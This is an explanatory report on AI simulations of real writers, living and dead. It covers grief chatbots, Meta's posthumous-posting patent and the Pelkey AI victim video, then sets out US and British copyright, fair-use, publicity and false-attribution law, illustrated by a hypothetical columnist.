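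Meta applied in 2023 for a patent on a way to keep dead users posting, and received it in December 2025. Several outlets reported on it early in 2026. As the law firm Reed Smith explains, the system customises a trained language model with one person's comments, likes, messages and reactions, and the model then interacts with other users when that person is absent or dead. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer and the patent's main author, wrote that an inactive account affects other users' experience, and that the effect is "much more severe and permanent" after a death. Munis (2026) reports in *Want to live forever?* that the psychologist Elaine Kasket took this to mean that Meta sees death as "an engagement problem".

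But no product exists, and Meta told Munis that it had "no plans to move forward with this example", though it will keep exploring uses for language models. A patent lets a company stop others from using an invention but doesn't require it to build anything. Microsoft filed a patent for a similar chatbot in 2017 and said it had no plans to develop it. For now, relatives can have Facebook or Instagram remove a dead person's account or label it "Remembering", after which nobody can log in.

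### Who chose the words

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother, with a clone of his spoken voice, forgave Horcasitas. Wales, not a language model, wrote the speech. She had struggled with her own statement because, she says in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she "couldn't help hear his voice" in her head. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation. The judge said "I loved that AI", called the forgiveness genuine and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum and more than the prosecutors had requested.

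On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that the court found "undue emotional weight" in the video, a phrase from Horcasitas's argument. The lawyer Evan Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court's main ground was reliability, because the video presented the sister's imagined words as coming directly from the victim. According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. Because the figure also claimed to be "a true representation" of Pelkey, they added that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

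Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. The court would then hear them as a sister's belief about her brother. The ruling concerns criminal sentencing and wouldn't bind Petrie's family, but it gives them reason to worry about their label, which lets readers suppose that Petrie would have agreed.

In January 2024 the podcast Dudesy released an hour of new stand-up in the style of George Carlin, the American comedian who died in 2008, and presented it as the work of an AI that had studied his material. Carlin's estate sued. A spokeswoman for one of the hosts then told the New York Times that the other host, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole special. In an April settlement, the makers agreed to take it down permanently and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness without the estate's approval. The parties did not disclose whether the makers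 paid anything, and because they settled, no court ruled on the legal questions. If the spokeswoman was right, Kultgen's imitation passed for an AI's, and that made it seem closer to Carlin than an ordinary impression would have.

In 2025, BBC Maestro launched a writing course under Agatha Christie's name, with her estate's approval. Scholars led by Mark Aldridge assembled the lessons from her letters, interviews and other writings. An actress, Vivien Keene, performed them, and AI gave her Christie's face and spoken voice. The makers said that AI had not written the script. The course is therefore close to a collection of Christie's own words, although combining remarks from different decades can create an argument she never made. The estate knows her papers well, but it also earns money from her name, and Christie, who died in 1976, never had a chance to consider such a course.

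In all three cases, people say that a person chose the words, whereas a model wrote the imitation Brian Sewell review in the London Standard. A human author can answer for the text. Wales, for example, can explain in court why she thinks her brother would forgive his killer. If a model had written the words of forgiveness, someone would have had to adopt the sentiment as their own belief before answering for it.

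### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Suppose the family's newsletter recommends a loan from a bank that Petrie criticised for twenty years. A subscriber who takes the loan may have a complaint, and so may a daughter who remembers what her mother thought of the bank. It is less obvious that Petrie has one. The case that she does runs like this:

1. Some of a person's interests concern the world and not only her own feelings. Petrie wants people to associate her with honest advice, and not merely to believe that they do.
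2. Other people can damage such an interest without her ever finding out.
3. If her ignorance doesn't prevent the damage while she lives, her death doesn't prevent it afterwards.
4. So the newsletter can damage an interest that Petrie had.
5. Damaging someone's serious interest without her permission or a good enough reason wrongs her.
6. So the newsletter can wrong Petrie.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the first four steps in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined harm as a setback to interests. He argued that if someone in a distant town slanders a woman and she never hears of it, her interest in her good name is still set back. Some interests, he thought, can also be set back after their owner's death.

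The main objection goes back to Epicurus, who observed that we and our death never exist at the same time. An interest needs somebody to hold it. Petrie no longer exists when the newsletter appears, so the newsletter can't harm Petrie, and a file of old columns has no interests to harm.

George Pitcher answered in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the living Petrie, the one who wrote the columns and cared about them. Pitcher denied that this requires a later event to change the past. If the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, he wrote, it would have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The world's end would make that description true without altering anything that happened in Reagan's term. In the same way, the newsletter makes it true of the living Petrie that one of her deepest concerns would come to nothing.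 Feinberg adopted this account.

Critics can accept Pitcher's logic and still doubt that the newsletter harms Petrie. Being the second-to-last president doesn't harm Reagan, so the comparison doesn't show that the newsletter harms her. Pitcher's account also implies something many people find hard to believe, that Petrie was already worse off at fifty, while happily writing about mortgages, because of a newsletter nobody had thought of yet.

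The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A reader may think that a colleague who mocked Petrie behind her back for ten years wronged her, even if she never learned of it or lost anything by it. That reader has already accepted that something can be bad for a person without affecting her experience, and will find it difficult to deny that the same is true after death. A reader who thinks the colleague did her no wrong will reject the argument long before it reaches the newsletter. A position in between is possible because a living person, unlike a dead one, always runs some risk of finding out.

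Even if the objection succeeds, other people still have claims. Subscribers shouldn't be misled about Petrie's views, a daughter who promised to leave the columns alone should keep her word, and people now alive may write more freely if they expect others to respect their wishes later. The argument, if it succeeds, covers only interests that the person really had, and Petrie might have been delighted by the newsletter. How long ago the person died seems to matter too. Plato went on writing speeches for Socrates for decades after Socrates died, and few readers today object.

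### Who might decide

Petrie herself is the best authority, and she could use a will or a letter to grant or refuse each of the permissions set out earlier separately. But most people leave no such instructions. Those who do are guessing about future technology, and they won't be alive to see the result and change their minds.

Her heirs knew her and can judge a particular proposal, but they may disagree with one another or need the subscription money. Wales evidently knew her brother well, but three judges still declined to treat her words as his.

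A platform that holds a person's messages can apply one rule to millions of accounts, as Facebook does with memorial pages, but it has a commercial interest in activity on the platform. If nobody decides who may imitate the dead, anyone may do so. That suits historians, parodists and people who want to imitate long-dead writers such as Plato. It also permits products like Grammarly's withdrawn tool, which Times Higher Education reported used both dead and living scholars without consent.

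These options can apply in sequence. Petrie's own instructions should come before her heirs' wishes, and it is easier to justify letting an heir refuse than letting an heir permit what she forbade. The heirs' veto should probably lapse after several decades. A daughter who pastes her mother's letters into a chatbot for her own use hardly needs a family vote, but a newsletter for thousands of readers affects everyone who knew Petrie. She left no instructions, and caution favours waiting. The family can start the newsletter next year as long as it keeps the archive, but it would find it much harder to undo five years of opinions that readers now take to be hers.

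### What mourners report

The evidence on whether such models help people grieve comes mostly from interviews and small studies. Manning and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend and were willing to talk to a simulation. Each spent about 20 minutes with a version that wrote in the first person as the deceased, and another 20 with a version that described the deceased in the third person, like a family archivist. GPT-4 drafted the replies from the participant's account of the person's character and way of communicating. A researcher lightly edited each reply and passed it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

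Participants liked the first person for its immediacy but feared that they might come to depend on it. They preferred the third person for exploring memories, though many talked to the archivist as if it were the relative. In both versions, emotional fit mattered more to them than factual accuracy. Since GPT-4 relied on the mourners' descriptions, part of the resemblance probably came from the mourners. The findings also cast doubt on third-person wording as a safeguard, because mourners who badly want to reach someone may still treat the model as that person.

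The Fudan researchers interviewed 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead for at least a month, so their study gives more evidence about sustained use, but it excludes anyone who stopped in distress before then. Both studies can show what some users value and fear, but not how common those reactions are among mourners in general, most of whom may never try such a simulation. In a survey that Beauchemin (2026) reports in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, most Canadians said they would not use one of these chatbots after losing a partner.

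Controlled results are scarcer. Manning and colleagues randomised the order of their two versions, which helps compare the designs but not mourners who use a model with mourners who don't. They knew of no earlier study in which people tried such systems hands-on. A proper trial would assign some mourners to a model and others to, say, a searchable archive of the same letters. It would also need to run long enough to detect prolonged grief disorder, which American psychiatrists diagnose in adults only a year or more after the death. An hour on Zoom can't show whether a model makes the disorder more likely. No trial of this kind seems to have been published.

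In a 1995 experiment on false memories, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a made-up story, supposedly from a relative, about getting lost in a shopping centre as a child. About a quarter came to remember it fully or partly, though later researchers have disputed how to count such memories. A story about a scarf from a model that sounds like one's grandmother is a similar kind of suggestion.

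Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, fears that these models will interrupt mourning. She told Munis that people have always apologised to the dead or professed their love for them, but that with a model "the seance never has to end". Kasket expects mourners to react very differently to the same profile, so even if someone measured an average effect, it might be a poor guide to how an individual would react.

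### Adverts from a grandmother

In 2024 Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, researchers at Cambridge, published three hypothetical scenarios about companies selling models that write as the dead. Each follows from an ordinary business practice.

In one scenario, a woman uploads her grandmother's messages to a service and enjoys the free trial of its premium version. When the trial ends, the simulated grandmother starts recommending a food delivery company. The woman feels that she has helped turn her grandmother into an advertisement. She wants to end the conversation respectfully, but the company provides no way to do this. The advert is persuasive, and therefore valuable to an advertiser, because she loved the person it imitates.

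In another scenario, a father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription so that a model of him can comfort his children. After his death, one child ignores it and receives a stream of emails written in his style. The other replies, finds the daily exchanges exhausting and feels guilty about wanting to stop. They can't cancel, because the contract was between their father and the company. The father consented fully, which shows that the dead person's permission isn't enough. In the last scenario, a dying mother leaves a model for her eight-year-old son, and its messages confuse him about whether he will see her again.

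Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that the people who receive the messages should also have to consent. They recommend restricting such services to adults and giving users a dignified way to retire a model. For Petrie's newsletter, an unsubscribe link would meet most of these requirements. Her children would need a stronger measure, since they may keep seeing her name in other people's inboxes.

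### What the law protects after death

| Place | What the law protects after death | For how long | Does it cover writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness in goods and advertising, and since 2025 digital replicas in audiovisual works and recordings | 70 years | A name on a product, but not a style |
| New York | A similar commercial right, with separate rules on digital replicas of performers that the state tightened in December 2025 | 40 years | A name in advertising or on goods, but not a style |
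| Tennessee | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues | A name, but the law defines "voice" as sound |
| European Union | Nothing under the General Data Protection Regulation, which leaves the dead to member states | No EU-wide term | Not the dead person's, though it protects living correspondents |
| China | Name, likeness, reputation and privacy, plus relatives' rights over personal information | No fixed term, but a close relative must bring the claim | Yes, if a text misuses the name, damages reputation or exposes private matters |

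The American laws protect the market value of an identity. In California and New York, they cover people whose identity had commercial value when they died, which might include Petrie but wouldn't include most of her readers. They also exempt many books, newspapers and similar works, so they might not apply to a newsletter at all. California, New York and Tennessee all treat the right as property that a person can leave to someone. Unless Petrie leaves it to someone else, it will pass to her heirs, who publish the newsletter. They could use it to stop a stranger from selling a "Joan Petrie" advice service, but it doesn't protect Petrie from them. Tennessee broadened its law in 2024 to cover simulated voices, but only audible ones.

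European countries have filled the gap in different ways. France lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data when they die, and Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. Emails that Petrie received from living readers stay protected throughout the EU, so a European publisher couldn't use her inbox freely just because she had died.

China's Civil Code comes closest to protecting the dead person. The person's spouse, children or parents can sue over damage to the dead person's name, reputation or privacy, and an opinion falsely attributed to the person in print could qualify. The country's data law lets close relatives obtain, correct or delete the person's information for the relatives' own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have barred companies from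 simulating the relatives of elderly users. An elderly widow could not have used a commercial model of her husband, even one that he had made for her.

Access to the texts may matter more in practice than any of these rights. Most US states have adopted a uniform law on digital assets. It allows an email provider to give an executor a list of a dead person's correspondents, but not the content of the messages unless that person consented or a court orders it. If Petrie lived in one of those states, her family would have her published columns and whatever she had sent them, but would probably never see what she wrote to anyone else.

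## Copyright and the imitation of style

US copyright normally protects Joan Petrie's columns for her lifetime and another 70 years, but she may not own it. If she writes as the newspaper's employee, the paper usually owns the columns, and a freelancer may have signed her rights away. The paper could then tune a model on them without infringing any copyright, and could object if Petrie tuned one herself. From here on, this report assumes that she is a freelancer who kept her rights. Her copyright lets her stop people from copying her columns, but it doesn't cover her style.

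### Where style ends and expression begins

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Style isn't on the list, but courts generally treat it the same way and protect only particular expression, such as sentences, scenes and developed characters. If copyright covered style, the first writer to use a style could charge later writers for using it.

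The leading case on the boundary between ideas and expression is Nichols v. Universal Pictures, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1930. Anne Nichols had written a hit play in which a Jewish man and an Irish woman marry secretly and set their fathers quarrelling. Universal then made a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand observed that anyone can describe a play in a series of ever more general summaries, ending with a bare statement of what it is about. At some point the summary contains only the author's ideas and none of her expression. Hand thought nobody could fix that point exactly. Nichols lost because the film had taken only a theme and stock characters from her play.

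Suppose that Petrie writes a comic story every December about a retired bank clerk, and that one of them begins like this:

> Edna Pruitt gave the bank forty years and the bank gave her a clock. Now she audited Christmas. "Gold I understand," she told the vicar, beside the crib. "Who signed for the myrrh?"

In one story, Edna discovers that the vicar has lent the Christmas collection to a bookmaker. She replaces the money from her savings and records it in the parish accounts as myrrh. A model could borrow from this story in several ways.

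| The new text | What it takes | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| "Colin paid the gym for a year and went for nine days. He kept the towel. It was, he told his wife, a £300 towel." | Short, flat sentences and a deflating joke about money | Free |
| A retired tax inspector demands receipts from the Easter bunny | The idea of applying bookkeeping to a holiday | Free |
| Edna Pruitt audits a village wedding, in entirely new sentences | A character | Probably infringes, if Edna is distinctive and consistent enough |
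| Doris Finch finds that her rector has lent the collection to a bookmaker, replaces it herself and records it as frankincense | The sequence of events | Probably infringes, though no sentence matches |
| Petrie's opening, with "bank" changed to "building society" and "vicar" to "priest" | Phrasing | Infringes |

Copyright protects her advice columns less than her stories. Under the merger doctrine, it does not cover wording that an idea more or less dictates, and there are few ways to write "pay off the card with the highest rate first".

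A similar style can still help show copyright infringement when a text also copies other elements. In 1987 the artist Saul Steinberg won a case over a film poster that resembled his New Yorker cover of Manhattan. The judge called style "one ingredient" of expression, but the poster had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings.

### How courts compare two texts

A copyright owner must show that the defendant copied her work and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. The federal appeals court in New York generally asks whether an ordinary observer would think that the second work was taken from the first. If a work mixes protected and unprotected material, the observer must ignore the unprotected material. The appeals court in California uses a two-part test. Experts can help compare elements such as plot, dialogue, characters, setting, mood and pace, and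 jurors then judge the overall impression. Mood and pace are close to style, so a good imitation of Petrie's manner could strengthen a claim over a borrowed plot.

A case about legal research shows how a judge can separate copying from coincidence. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a search tool on questions that its contractors had based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains for the appeals court that the trial judge compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the training question and with the court opinion it summarised, because two people who summarise the same opinion will share some words anyway. For 2,243 headnotes, the question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.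 A court could compare a model's Edna story with Petrie's in the same way, using other stories about fussy clerks as the third text.

A model's summary of a novel can infringe copyright even if it doesn't imitate the novel's style. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the main group of copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, refused to dismiss a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He held that a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, and left the question of fair use for later. Summarizing a novelist's plots in detail might therefore be legally riskier than imitating the novelist's style in a new story.

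### Copying, retaining and producing text

Building a model of Petrie involves three acts that copyright law treats separately. The builder first copies her columns to train the model. The finished model may retain some of them in its parameters. Finally, it produces new text, which may resemble hers closely enough to infringe.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled, two days apart, on complaints that AI companies had trained language models on authors' books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled on a complaint by three authors about Anthropic's Claude. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a similar complaint by thirteen authors about Llama, Meta's family of language models.

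Neither decision depended on what the models retained. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the books (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025), but the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. In Kadrey, Chhabria notes that neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). A model tuned repeatedly on one writer's work might retain more.

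If a model's text takes only Petrie's style, the text does not infringe her copyright. Her complaint then has to be about the copying done earlier to build the model. She never saw that copying, and the builder will probably argue that it was fair use.

### Fair use and the market for her work

Fair use is a defence that allows some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

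- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The first factor favors a use that is "transformative", meaning roughly that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. Both judges thought training a general language model easily met this description. They disagreed about the fourth factor, which Chhabria, following the Supreme Court, treated as the most important.

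Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm an author's market. The model might reproduce the books, but Llama reproduced too little to matter. Authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data, but he rejected this argument as circular, because every defendant who wins on fair use has avoided paying a fee. The third was market dilution. People can use a trained model to produce huge numbers of competing books that copy no sentences, and those books may take sales from the originals or make them harder to find. He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution", and expected this argument to win many future cases.

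The argument failed in this case because the plaintiffs had barely raised it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3, and they offered no sales evidence in reply. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether those books would compete with the plaintiffs' own, how many sales the plaintiffs would lose, and how much of the damage depended on Meta's copying.

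The last question is easy to overlook. Suppose Petrie would sell 5,000 copies of a book of her columns if language models didn't exist, 4,600 if companies trained them without copyrighted books, and 4,000 if companies trained them on everything. She has lost 1,000 sales to language models, but only 600 of those count, because she would have lost the other 400 even to models trained only on out-of-copyright books.

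Alsup gave dilution no weight. He compared it to the competition that would follow from "training schoolchildren to write well", and thought the Copyright Act was not concerned with either. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, confirms that he declined to recognise harm from an "explosion of competing works". Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a schoolchild can't produce countless books with almost no effort. Chhabria has the stronger argument on scale, but scale alone doesn't establish that the harm is one that copyright exists to prevent.

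Alsup ruled against Anthropic on a separate point, its use of pirated books to build a permanent library. Authors later obtained a $1.5 billion class settlement from the company, in what LexisNexis describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history. Because the settlement concerned piracy, it does not indicate how much a company might owe for imitating an author's style.

### Can lawful imitations cause unlawful harm?

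Meta and a group of law professors argued in Kadrey that a model's output matters under the fourth fair-use factor only if the output itself infringes. A good reason for this view is that the fourth factor could otherwise give Petrie some of the control over style that section 102(b) denies her. Anyone may write dry columns about credit cards, yet she could defeat a fair-use defence by pointing to dry columns that a model wrote.

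In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, law professor Matthew Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. The invented sales figures show why this argument has some force. If companies trained on everything except Petrie's columns, she might sell 4,010 copies instead of 4,000, so the use of her own work accounts for ten of the 600 lost sales. The other 590 depend on the use of other people's work.

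Chhabria's answer to the narrower view rests on the copying. Someone who reads Petrie and imitates her needs no fair-use defence, because reading isn't copying, but a company that copies a thousand columns does. Judges must then ask what would happen if conduct of that kind became widespread, so they can count more than ten lost sales. He also rejected Meta's claim that it had copied the books only to reach unprotected "functional elements", because models learn from word order, word choice and grammar, which are how people express ideas. The precedents Meta cited involved companies that copied computer code to make compatible games, and those games did not benefit from any creative expression in the code.

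This answer is persuasive about why the copying needs a justification, but less so about why competition that would be lawful from anyone else should count against the copier. No appeals court has settled that question for generative models, and a reasonable judge could still agree with Meta.

### Tuning on one living author

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the law professor Jane Ginsburg, argue that a model tuned on one author's collected works is harder to defend as fair use than a general one. General training has many uses that don't threaten any particular author, while this kind of tuning aims the model at the author's own market. The US Copyright Office wrote in a 2025 report that fine-tuning "usually narrows down the model's capabilities" and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original work. The use is then less transformative under the first fair use factor and more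 likely to replace the author's work under the fourth. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that such tuning should not be fair use when its purpose is to emulate the author.

Tuning also weakens Sag's objection, because the harm is no longer collective. If the newspaper's tuned model cuts Petrie's sales from 4,000 to 3,000, the loss depends on copying her columns and nobody else's. In his brief, Sag accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm "in appropriate circumstances", though this doesn't amount to endorsing the case against tuning.

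The evidence for such a loss is incomplete. Chhabria suggested that AI books wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales much but might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers' preference for tuned imitations in their blind tests undermines his view that famous authors have little to fear. But people who buy a Christie novel usually want one by Christie, and the researchers acknowledge that these tests can't show what readers would choose if they knew a machine wrote the text. A lower price might still win some of them over.

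Their experiment is more useful for Chhabria's question about how much depends on the copying. It compared tuned with untuned models, so it can help show what tuning adds, but not what general training adds, because all the models had already been trained on vast collections that included copyrighted works.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies could train general models on copyrighted books if they prevented the models from producing non-parodic imitations of individual authors. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026, when ChatGPT was refusing to copy a named writer's exact style, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). Users can sometimes get around such a block by rephrasing the request. The compromise would also give authors something close to the protection for style that the statute withholds,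 but only against companies that want to rely on fair use. Another suggestion is to make fair use depend on a prominent notice that a machine wrote the text. "Advice from Joan Petrie" already carries a notice, but the blind tests did not settle whether it saves her any sales.

### The rulings since June 2025

A table by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists three fair-use decisions on AI training as of 30 July 2026: Bartz, Kadrey and the trial court's 2025 ruling against ROSS. Bartz had settled, and Kadrey had no immediate appeal on fair use, though a trial on other issues was due.

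On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling against ROSS. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did fair use a disservice.

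ROSS's tool was not generative. It showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and none of the headnotes ROSS had copied, but ROSS still lost. This counts against the view that a lawful output excuses the copying behind it. The newspaper's Petrie service resembles ROSS's tool in that it would use her columns to compete with them. But the service would write new text, and the court said explicitly that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. Lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

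Two large cases could soon produce a ruling on dilution:

- **OpenAI and Microsoft, New York.** The parties asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders, reports Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Several briefs attack market dilution, and OpenAI counts the US government among its supporters, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that training isn't transformative and that the harm to authors' markets counts. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.
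- **Anthropic, California.** Music publishers are suing over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics by an AI might be fair use, but nine days later called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend and try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* explains.

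None of these rulings concerns a model tuned on a single author's work.

### Who owns text in a borrowed voice

Suppose the newspaper's service writes a good answer about student loans. Petrie doesn't own it, because it copies only her style. In the United States the newspaper probably doesn't own it either, because no human wrote it.

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyrightability that using AI as a tool doesn't forfeit copyright protection for what a person contributes. But prompts alone, however long they took to write, generally don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A person can hold copyright in their own writing where it remains recognisable in the output, and in their creative changes to the output or creative arrangement of it. The Office decides case by case, and applicants for registration must disclose machine-written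 material if there is more than a trivial amount.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his machine as its only author. In March 2025, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court did not decide this because he had raised the argument too late. The ruling therefore does not settle how much a person must add to a machine's output to count as its author.

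When Petrie drafts a column with a model, she may own the copyright in only part of it. Her three points are mostly ideas, which nobody can own. If she rewrites half of the draft, she owns the rewritten half and perhaps the arrangement of the whole. If she changes only ten words, a rival paper could reprint nearly all of the column without infringing her copyright. Tuning the model on her own columns doesn't strengthen her claim to the new sentences it writes, because copyright doesn't protect her style. She still owns any of her old sentences that the model repeats.

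British law is more willing to recognise a person as the author of a computer-generated text. When a text has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author, and protection lasts for 50 years. If a London newspaper ran the service, somebody might therefore own the answer about student loans. It isn't clear who, since the newspaper ordered the service but another company may have built the model. In a 2006 case about images in a pool video game, an English court treated the programmer, rather than the player, as the author. It is also unclear whether a text without a human author can meet the modern requirement of originality, which is that a work reflect its author's own creative choices. Section 9(3) gives the imitated writer no rights, so Petrie would not own any of the answers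 written in her voice, even if the newspaper did.

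## Legal rights in a name and an identity

Copyright law lets anyone use Joan Petrie's style, but "Advice from Joan Petrie" also uses her name, which other laws govern. A company could owe her money for putting her name on its product even if it never copied a sentence of hers. The table lists four claims she might bring.

| Claim | What she must prove | Does it depend on misleading people? |
|---|---|---|
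| Right of publicity | Someone used her name or identity for commercial gain without her consent | No |
| False endorsement | A product is likely to make buyers think she approved it or took part in it | Yes |
| Defamation | Someone was at fault in publishing a false statement of fact about her that damages her reputation | Yes, because readers must be able to take the statement as fact |
| False attribution of authorship | Someone presented a work as hers when she didn't write it | Yes |

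### What each claim requires

The right of publicity comes mainly from US state law. LegalReader quotes the journalist Julia Angwin, who counts at least 25 states with such statutes. Britain has no equivalent. A right-of-publicity claim doesn't depend on deception, so disclosing that software writes the answers is no defence. The newspaper is still selling Petrie's name, even if the disclosure shows that it didn't mislead its subscribers.

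False endorsement falls under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, and small differences in wording can decide a case. Stephen King wrote the short story "The Lawnmower Man" but had no part in the script or production of the 1992 film *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*. A federal appeals court in New York barred the possessive credit, which implied that the film was his, but let the makers say they had based it on his story. By the same reasoning, "Advice from Joan Petrie" is riskier than "Answers from a model trained on Joan Petrie's columns".

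In a US defamation case, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was careless, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An invented quotation can be defamatory because it is a false statement about what someone said. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood if it materially changes their meaning. Bad work published under someone's name can also be defamatory. In 1960, New York's highest court let a lawyer named Clevenger sue for libel after his former publisher brought out an error-filled edition of a legal manual under his name. Most answers from the newspaper's service would not harm Petrie's reputation, so she would have to find one that makes her look dishonest or incompetent.

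Under section 84 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, people can object when someone falsely attributes a literary work to them. They needn't be famous or prove that they lost money. American law gives a similar right to painters and sculptors but not to writers, who have to rely on the other three claims.

### A singer and a diarist

In the mid-1980s, Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. California's publicity statute didn't help Midler because the voice in the commercial wasn't hers, but in Midler v. Ford (1988) a federal appeals court allowed her to sue under judge-made law. It held that a seller commits a wrong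 by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court called a voice "more personal than any work of authorship", and Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes that phrase in *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026).

A writer would have to persuade a court to extend that rule from sound to prose. Her best precedent is probably White v. Samsung, which the same appeals court decided in 1992. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The advert didn't name or picture Vanna White, the show's hostess, but viewers could easily tell that the robot represented her. The court let White take a claim to a jury, reasoning that a company can exploit someone's identity without using their name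 or face.

The closest British case is about imitating a person's writing. Alan Clark was a Conservative politician famous for his indiscreet published diaries. In 1997 London's Evening Standard began a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", with his photograph at the top. Its introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining Clark's entries. Clark sued for false attribution and for passing off, a claim against traders who misrepresent their goods as somebody else's.

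Clark won both claims in 1998. Mr Justice Lightman found that the headline and photograph gave the impression that Clark was the author, and that the less prominent introduction wasn't enough to correct it. For passing off, it mattered that a substantial number of readers were likely to be wrong about who wrote the column and that this could damage Clark's standing as an author. For false attribution, the judge asked what a reasonable reader would take the column to mean. The ruling left the paper free to continue the parody if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

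The ruling depended on the heading, not on how well Bradshaw imitated Clark. A clumsy parody under the same heading would probably also have been unlawful, while Bradshaw could lawfully have published even a brilliant one under his own name. The Evening Standard later became the London Standard, which published the AI review in Brian Sewell's style.

In an earlier British case, the News of the World interviewed the singer Dorothy Squires about her marriage and ran a first-person article under her name. She sued, and a jury awarded her damages for libel and a further £100 for false attribution. A chatbot that turns somebody's published interviews into new first-person answers does something similar, but without interviewing the person itself.

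### Grammarly's borrowed experts

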